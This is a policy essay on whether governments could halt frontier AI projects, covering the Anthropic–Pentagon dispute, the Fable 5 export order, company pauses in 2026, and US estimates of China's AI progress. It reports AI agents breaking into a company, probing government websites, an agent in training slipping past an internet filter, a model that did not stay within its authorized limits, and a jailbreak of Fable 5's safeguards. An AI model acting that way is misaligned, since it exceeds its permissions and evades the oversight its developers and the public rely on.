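Supporters of the fast scenarios care mainly about what models can do. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes on Agent-4 in the autumn of 2027, so Illinois's auditors would arrive too late to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor care mainly about how people use AI. If adoption rises in a straight line, more than two-thirds of firms still won't be using it when the audits start, and regulators will have had time to learn from those that are. The two camps can therefore agree on SB 315's dates and still disagree about whether it is late. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, took the faster view of AI progress when he objected to the three-year override,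 saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

Neither measure is a very good guide to danger. A model that can do tasks 23 times as long isn't 23 times as dangerous, and one that fails half the time may be useless for work where mistakes have serious consequences. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real jobs. The best models are now too capable for the test to measure well, so it can't show whether the recent pace has continued.

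The adoption figure counts a bakery that writes ads with a chatbot the same as a bank whose AI agents move money. Two readings eight months apart are too few to show whether growth is speeding up, and new technologies often spread slowly at first and then much faster. The figure also covers little of what happens inside AI companies.

The better measure depends on the law. Adoption is a sensible guide for rules on hiring software, which can't do much harm until employers use it. SB 315's audits apply to frontier developers, whose models can do harm before anyone else has them, so the time horizon seems the better measure there. Lawmakers can also write rules that keep working as AI advances. A duty to audit the most capable models will still cover the most capable ones in 2028, but the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations could miss a dangerous model that took less computing power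 to train.

### Laws passed in a hurry

Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, and five days later the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The House rejected the plan on September 29, and the stock market had one of its worst days in decades. Congress passed a revised version on October 3. In March 2020, the Senate passed the $2.2 trillion CARES Act six days after its introduction, and the president signed it two days later. Britain's Coronavirus Act, which gave ministers broad emergency powers, became law in six days.

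In each case, the harm was already happening and visible in share prices or hospital wards, and waiting even another week looked damaging. The American laws also mostly handed out money through agencies that already knew how to do it. New rules for the banks took far longer. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed, and banks didn't have to comply with its limits on speculative trading until 2015.

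The quickest recent AI rule also followed a visible harm. Early in 2026, people used Musk's chatbot Grok to make fake nude images of real women. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* links the outrage over those images to the EU's ban on such tools. Lawmakers added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, which was already under negotiation, and it took effect on December 2. That took about 11 months, compared with more than five years for the AI Act's enforcement powers. But the victims were easy to identify and few people would defend the product, and neither would be true of a ban on using an unreleased model for research.

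Britain responded to the Hugging Face breach within about three months. On October 19, the government proposed a new clause on AI for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The details will depend on secondary legislation and consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Commentators disagree about how much the clause does. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) thinks it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, and she objects that Parliament had only about one day to examine it. Miller, in *Cyber security*, complains that the clause is too narrow because it lets the government gather information only after people have lost oversight or control of an AI agent. Reporting near misses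 would remain voluntary. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Much will depend on the secondary legislation, which is one drawback of passing a clause before working out the details.

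## Would governments halt, seize or nationalize an AI project?

A US president can sometimes stop an AI company without waiting for Congress. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department and within hours switched off its two most powerful models for all customers worldwide. They stayed off for most of the month. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with its models.

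The American government is therefore willing to coerce a leading AI developer. But as far as the public record shows, it hasn't ordered one to stop training a model. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, each company made the decision itself.

### The powers a president already has

In full nationalization, the government owns an AI project. In softer versions, the company stays private but the government controls much of what it does through contracts, orders and security rules. The main American tools run roughly from mild to severe:

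| Tool | What the government can do | Main limit | Use against AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Set conditions for companies that sell to it | A company can turn down the contract | The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic |
| Supply-chain designation | Keep a product out of military systems and contractors' defense work | Other customers can still buy it | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Export controls | Require a license before foreigners receive a technology | Using a model online may not count as an export | Anthropic, June 2026 |
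| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings that involve foreign interests | Congress exempted "informational materials" | No known use against a model |
| Defense Production Act (DPA) | Put defense contracts first and direct scarce supplies | Its use to stop research is untested | Reporting rules in 2023, a threat in 2026 |
| Seizure or ownership | Run the project itself | Probably needs Congress, and the owners must receive compensation | None |

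President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. The order didn't require any particular test, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* outlines a much more aggressive use of the act in a footnote. The government could claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else had enough for a frontier training run. This would work almost like a ban, and the government wouldn't need to own any AI company. The act's wording appears to allow this, but according to the footnote, the feasibility of doing so is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

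The Supreme Court's best-known ruling on government seizure of private industry is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no authority to do this. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided against it. The Defense Production Act did let the government requisition property at the time, but Truman's lawyers considered the procedure too slow and cumbersome, and he did not use it. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so the act gives presidents less power today than it gave Truman.

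Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case has guided many later rulings. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies its wishes. An order to halt AI training under the DPA might fall between the first two of these cases, because Congress gave presidents broad powers over defense production but wasn't thinking about stopping research.

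The Court ruled against Truman, but it took nearly eight weeks to stop him. At the pace research reaches in *AI 2027*, eight weeks would be enough for years of ordinary progress. A president could break the law and get what he wanted before the judges ruled, and a company could ignore a lawful order for a few weeks while its lawyers argued.

Buying a company outright would avoid some of these problems but would be extremely expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). That is close to what the United States spends on its military in a year, and it would buy only one of several leading developers. Contracts and orders are much cheaper, which is one reason to expect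 soft nationalization before full nationalization.

### Designing a state project that can stop

Aschenbrenner expects some form of government project, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has asked for one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* discusses how a project under direct government control could avoid making things worse, but takes no position on whether it would be a good idea.

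Its answer depends heavily on rules that the government adopts before it needs them. A board of technical experts would have to approve new training runs and any expansion of what the AI systems may do, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Either the leadership or the technical staff could start an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the developers would have to show that continuing was safe before they could go on. Staff would report new abilities well below the level that triggers a halt, which would give the board some warning.

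The proposal also includes a fast channel for alarming news, modeled on CRITIC, a system American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In 2026, by comparison, the Australian prime minister's office learned of OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal nine days after the company's email arrived.

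This board would be stronger than the committee in *AI 2027*, which includes the company's own leaders. But to create it, a government that started a project to beat China would have to give independent experts the power to stop that project. A president might well refuse, or appoint experts who were unlikely to use that power.

A government can also acquire the power to stop a company without owning it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development in an emergency. In a June essay quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a narrower power, writing that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" when outside assessors find unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and days later Anthropic argued that it had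 received neither.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two sides later disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude wouldn't be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

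In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its restrictions, or to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused. In a public statement on February 26, he pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that Anthropic endangered it.

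Hegseth chose the designation and made it formal in March. The government normally reserves the label for companies with links to foreign adversaries, and this was reportedly its first public use against an American company, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Hegseth didn't carry out the other threat, so the dispute never tested whether the government can use the DPA to force a developer to change a model.

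The Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In the spring, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation, while the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in the San Francisco case. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that designating the company a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin wrote that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticizing them, and had no articulable basis to believe it would sabotage its model.

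The Washington court reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the military considered necessary. Anthropic had itself said that it builds restrictions into the model. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law before them concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," and didn't require a bad motive.

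Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She didn't think a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law was meant to cover, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "supply-chain risk", which suggests a hidden flaw or a hostile owner. But the majority's worry has some basis, because an army that depends on a model can't easily check what its developer changed in the last update.

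After the ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies could still buy it. Lin's ruling against the parallel designation remained in effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon wanted to use a powerful model with fewer restrictions, not to slow AI down. The designation punished the developer for keeping its restrictions but failed to commandeer the model, because the Pentagon still didn't get it on the terms it wanted. Other developers may conclude that safeguards in a military model are a legal liability. The officials in *AI 2027* have priorities similar to the Pentagon's.

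### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations that used it to find and repair security flaws.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their report reached the government, and three days after the release the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

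The two sides described the flaw very differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it could make a cyber weapon operable, and that the administration had acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases.

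Anthropic then tested older and weaker models, and several found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the Amazon method gave attackers almost nothing new.

The results come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from them. But Anthropic says that researchers at the government's CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government hasn't published equally detailed evidence for its side. Based on the public evidence, the danger looks too small to justify a worldwide shutdown, though officials may have known something they didn't disclose.

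The decision also went through few checks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order had no interagency review and needed none. Ordinary license applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order, and said CAISI was responsible for the department's assessments of frontier models. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies.

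The government acted quickly enough this time. Commerce cut off worldwide access to a model in an evening, while Illinois's law will take about 18 months to produce its first audit. Commerce could move that fast because it sent the letter without most of the steps that might have shown officials whether they were right.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department issued the Anthropic order as an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license from then on. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and thinks its legal basis was at least plausible.

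He finds the case strongest for weights, because a person who receives them has the technology itself. But Fable 5's customers never receive its weights; they send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers. A rule about weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. Under the regulations, showing a technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone isn't enough, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The letter also cited a provision about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, even though the order applied to all foreigners.

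The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. The regulations don't treat sharing the version of a program that a computer runs with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it.

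Emergency economic powers would have been an even worse fit, because the main statute exempts informational materials and a model's answers arguably qualify. The powers do cover many dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left the question unresolved. Similarly, in the 1990s the government put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that court rulings and executive decisions eventually rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

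Even a legal export order would be a poor way to stop a dangerous project, because it only restricts who may receive a technology. American employees could have continued using Mythos 5 for research, and Anthropic could have started training its successor immediately. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has no customers, so a similar order would have removed OpenBrain's foreign researchers from the project but left Agent-4 running.

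### Permission to release

Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organizations. Tech Policy Press reports that foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. On June 30, Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Access to Mythos 5 stayed limited, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to restore access for its other domestic and foreign partners.

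Anthropic had to make concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It also promised the government that it would look for and address security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that he could restore the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

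Lutnick also wrote on social media that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). That sounds a lot like licensing, though ten days before the shutdown Trump had signed an order disclaiming any authority for mandatory licenses.

OpenAI felt the effects within two weeks. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners the administration had approved. Sam Altman said the process wasn't "optimal," and the company warned against making it the long-term default. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary scheme, he answered that companies now knew the government had "tools" at its disposal to limit a model's spread.

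Washington therefore gained some control over releases in 2026, mainly by making an example of one company. Narayanan and Kapoor had already cited the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a worrying sign of where attempts to contain AI could lead. The June order supports their fear that such measures escalate, although the government retreated quickly once it had promises it could present as a success.

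European lawmakers described the shutdown as an American "kill switch" and said the EU needed AI of its own. Critics in the United States thought it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. The European Commission can order a model off the European market, but it can't stop an American company from training one, and it had no say in June when Europeans lost access to Fable 5.

### The pauses of 2026

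The companies stopped or delayed much more of their work than the government did, mostly after their own agents had caused trouble.

| What stopped or slowed | Who decided | When |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce barred foreigners, and Anthropic shut off everyone | June 12–30, with Mythos 5 partly restored on June 26 |
| Wide release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | From late June |
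| Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that lacked stronger controls | OpenAI | From early August |
| Training to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release | OpenAI | Two weeks, announced August 18 |
| OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Until August 28 |
| Outside cyber tests and riskier training tasks | Anthropic | Several weeks, disclosed August 31 |
| Launch of a Muse model | Meta | Disclosed by mid-September |
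| Other training, testing and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | From late September, until it trusted its new safeguards |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Planned for October, shelved by September 28 |
| Approvals of data centers in Texas | Governor Greg Abbott | 2026 |

The late September pause was the broadest. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

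These decisions weaken the assumption that a company in a race will never stop by itself. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sees worse signs than these and carries on. But most of the real pauses were short or partial. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by only about 8 percent in two weeks (2^(14/122)). OpenAI could also end its pauses whenever it decided that its own safeguards were good enough, without any outside body's agreement.

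Abbott's pause is the only one in the table that a state government ordered. Stopping approvals for data centers can limit how much computing power companies have in a few years, but it doesn't affect training on chips they already own.

### Is there a will to stop?

In 2025, Vance was unsure whether the United States could pause AI development. Trump sounded more certain in September 2026, when he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. Earlier that month, he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

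On September 29, Trump and six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it commits their companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court, and an auditor who reports to a company's board can't order a halt.

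Five days later, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. The appointment and the planned transfer of senior CAISI officials to the White House may give the president better information and someone to call in an emergency. But the steel case showed that a president can't create new powers over private companies by assigning someone to use them.

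Pressure to slow down came from inside the industry instead. After the employees petitioned for a government power to slow AI development, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. It called for embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right." Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

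A leading company may find it convenient to ask for a slowdown that would also bind its rivals. Executives who want to limit the pace of frontier development need the government's help because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down could face antitrust suits, and any of them could defect. A law or an order would bind all of them at once.

The best test of the government's willingness to stop an AI project came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Later disclosures showed that agents had also probed the government's own websites. Officials opened investigations, but no public federal order stopped OpenAI's training. A month earlier, the government had shut down a commercial model over a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, revealed minor flaws other models could find.

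Part of the reason may be legal. Export controls apply to a product that foreigners can use, and the main model in the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased prototype. Politics may also have mattered. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other similarly capable models. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. If politics was the main reason, the government's willingness to act depends partly on which company has the dangerous model, and a developer on good terms with the White House could expect more time before the government acts.

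## Do intelligence agencies know how far rival countries have got?

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government knows more about OpenBrain, the leading American AI company, than most of the American government does. Chinese spies have worked there for years, keeping up with its algorithmic secrets and sometimes stealing code. China learns what Agent-3 can do, how it is designed, and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4 before losing its last spy there in August 2027.

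Washington's view of DeepCent is narrower. OpenBrain's leaders and the officials on the committee rely mainly on one estimate, that China is two months behind. The main text doesn't explain how anyone measured this gap before the committee votes.

Both governments act on their estimates. China steals the weights because its own models are too weak to keep up, and later its diplomats seek an arms control treaty because they fear losing. The Americans turn them down and keep going, because a two-month lead seems too small to risk.

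### What a lead is worth

A country's lead is roughly how long it can slow down before a rival overtakes it. Amodei made this argument in his September essay on pacing AI, writing that any slowdown by democracies "will be limited by the lead" their companies have over China's. He had already agreed in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone.

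A two-month lead can allow a pause of more than two months. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithmic progress 25 times as fast as normal in August 2027, up from 10 times in June. At an average of about 17.5 times, OpenBrain has made 35 months of ordinary progress in the last two months (2 × 17.5). DeepCent is working at 10 times the normal speed, so it would need about three and a half months to cover the same ground, or somewhat less if its own research sped up. In the slowdown ending, outside researchers need only weeks to prove that Agent-4 is misaligned. If the estimate of the gap was right, the committee could have paused for long enough to investigate, and OpenBrain would still have been ahead.

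A better estimate of a rival's progress wouldn't help much if nobody had decided what to do with it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead was always better. If so, no intelligence finding could justify a pause. A president who wanted to use such findings would have to decide beforehand how large a lead is enough, for example by agreeing to pause for up to half of any lead above six months.

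A perceived lead may also make talks easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve talks with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### What outsiders can count

Some of a rival's AI program is visible from abroad. Satellites can photograph large data centers and power plants, and anyone can test a published model. Trade records and factory output give a rough idea of how many chips a country has, although smuggling makes the count less reliable. Plan A's chip declarations would make it much more accurate.

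A rival's hardware limits what it can do but doesn't show how far it has got. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which it converts to a lead of one or two years. Comparisons of published models usually give a lead of well under a year. An analyst would have to explain the difference, which might arise because Chinese developers use chips more efficiently, have more chips than the count shows, or are learning from American models.

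Other inputs are even easier to misread. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. She also gives little weight to stories of star researchers returning to China. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

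The most useful information is harder to get, because unreleased models, new training methods and the use of AI inside a company leave few traces that outsiders can see. Someone might be able to explain a better algorithm in a short conversation, and a satellite photograph of a data center looks the same whether the chips are serving customers or training the next model. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that the West has limited visibility into China's unpublished models, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

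To learn about these, an agency needs spies, intercepted messages or an employee willing to talk. There is some evidence for *AI 2027*'s view of Chinese espionage. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit China. That case concerned hardware designs rather than model weights, and one conviction is not enough to estimate how many spies remain. American espionage against Chinese developers is also secret.

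In one respect, the asymmetry is reversed in 2026. Leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so CAISI can study them without espionage. CAISI would lose this advantage if Chinese companies stopped publishing, as DeepCent effectively does in the scenario when it moves into a sealed compound.

### What American agencies have said

DeepSeek's R1 model shocked investors in January 2025, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Officials had less reason to be surprised, because DeepSeek had published the model R1 was built on, with a technical report, about a month earlier. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, told the columnist Ezra Klein that the White House had been watching the company since around November 2023.

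Buchanan said this in March 2025, when it was easy to claim foresight. In their public 2024 threat assessment, the intelligence agencies had called Chinese companies world leaders in voice and image recognition and in surveillance, but did not estimate how close their language models were to American ones. This record is consistent with a government in which some specialists, but few other people, were paying attention.

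The later assessments describe China's aims more clearly than its progress. The 2025 edition said China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, according to Martina, Zengerle and Banco in *China poses top military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. The edition of March 18, 2026, called China the most capable competitor in AI and repeated the 2030 goal, according to The Cipher Brief. Neither statement says how many months separate the two countries, though the classified versions may.

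Qian complains that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and a threat assessment that leads with a 2030 target makes that mistake more likely. The ambitions themselves are also disputed. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and aren't aiming for AGI. If so, an agency could measure the gap between the two countries correctly and still be wrong about whether China is in the race to AGI that American officials have in mind.

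The agencies have been more specific about copying. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation of American models (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)). Much of the evidence is on American servers, so the government can learn something about Chinese methods if American companies share their records. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

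Recent administrations have told the agencies to do more. Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security ordered a review of intelligence priorities, mainly to identify foreign threats to American AI. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and called for collecting and sharing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, with the Energy Department and CAISI taking part. The defense authorization law of December 2025 required the Pentagon to form a committee on advanced AI, including AGI, and to consider what adversaries are doing.

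The agencies also need people who can interpret what they collect, and these instructions don't supply them. An analyst with a stolen description of a training method needs to know whether it would work, which few people outside the leading companies can judge. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, called a talent shortage the single greatest obstacle to the government's use of AI for national security. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood was still asking a House committee for "talent-dense" government offices devoted to AI. CAISI, the most obvious partner for the intelligence agencies, had no open positions that September.

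### Months behind

The gap is usually measured in time. If the best American model reaches a certain score in January and a Chinese model first matches it in August, the Chinese developer is seven months behind on that test.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* applies this method to the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. It finds a fairly steady lag of about seven months up to April 2026. Epoch's comparison of open-weight models with the frontier has shown a lag of about four months since January 2026. This is only a rough measure of the gap between countries, because some open models come from outside China and some Chinese models are closed. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks.

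David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, guessed in 2025 that China was three to six months behind the United States, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. In May 2026, Anthropic forecast that the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closes loopholes in its chip controls and cracks down on distillation, according to The Decoder. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures.

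| Source | Basis | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, 2025 | Personal judgment | 3–6 months |
| Epoch, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models against the frontier | About 4 months |
| America First Policy Institute, to April 2026 | Best American and Chinese models on Epoch's index | About 7 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber tasks only | 4–7 months |
| Astral Codex Ten | Total compute | 1–2 years |
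| Anthropic, for 2028 | Forecast that assumes tighter controls | 12–24 months |

Other comparisons can't be converted into a lead in months. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* reports that Stanford's AI Index gave the top American model a 2.7 percent lead in March 2026 in the Arena ratings, which are based on which answers people prefer. Models with similar ratings could still differ greatly in their ability to do research. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shrank from 17.5 points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later, partly because the best models were nearing the maximum score.

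Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 but fell to ninth by mid-September as other models overtook it. An intelligence report that took three months to write and approve would have been out of date by the time it was released.

A seven-month lead matters more when AI improves faster. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, the leader's models can do tasks twice as long as its rival's can. If it doubles every four months, the tasks are about 3.4 times as long (2^(7/4)).

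### The models nobody has published

Released models give only a lower bound on a rival's ability, because a developer may have a better model that it hasn't finished testing, can't afford to run for customers, or prefers to keep secret. Test scores can overstate even that lower bound, because developers can train models to do well on popular tests.

American companies hold models back too, so hidden progress could change the gap in either direction:

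true lead = public lead + American head start in secret − Chinese head start in secret

Suppose the public lead is seven months. If the best unreleased American model is three months ahead of released American models, and the best unreleased Chinese model is one month ahead of released Chinese models, the true lead is nine months. If the American gap is one month and the Chinese gap is six, the true lead is two months, as in *AI 2027*. An analyst who could see only published models would report seven months in both cases.

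The first case seems more likely in 2026. OpenAI had an unreleased prototype that could break into another company, and American developers have more computing power to spare for secret work. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told Communist Party leaders that China must "face up to the gap," according to Senate testimony by Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic. But the formula shows why a confident public estimate can't rule out a surprise.

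The America First Policy Institute argues that the steady lag between Chinese and American models looks like the time it takes to copy an American model through distillation and release the result. It concludes that the United States should stop distillation to widen its lead. Published research and a constant shortage of chips could also produce a steady lag. If the institute is right, Chinese developers might slow down when American ones did, because they would have fewer new models to copy. That would weaken the claim that China would race ahead during a pause.

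### Two Cold War mistakes

On July 1, 1949, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on August 29, nearly four years before the most probable date. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific on September 3. The CIA was still circulating the old estimate on September 20, three days before President Truman announced the test.

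Spies had given the Soviets the design of the American plutonium bomb. American analysts didn't know how much had leaked, and they also misjudged the Soviet supply of uranium. Analysts of Chinese AI could make similar mistakes about stolen methods and smuggled chips. But a bomb test spreads radioactive material that anyone with the right aircraft can collect, while a successful training run leaves no such evidence. If a Chinese company built the equivalent of Agent-4 and kept it for its own research, Washington might not find out within five days, or at all.

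A decade later, American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, they estimated that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed more of the country, the agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the actual number was probably even lower.

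Analysts had reasoned from what Soviet factories could build to what they would build, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. There is similar reason to doubt claims based on China's electricity or its 2030 plan, and estimates from companies that want tighter export controls or lighter regulation. Satellites could correct the missile estimates because missiles stand on launch pads, where they can be seen and counted. Satellites can also help count data centers, so they could correct an exaggerated estimate of China's computing power, but not an exaggerated estimate of its algorithms.

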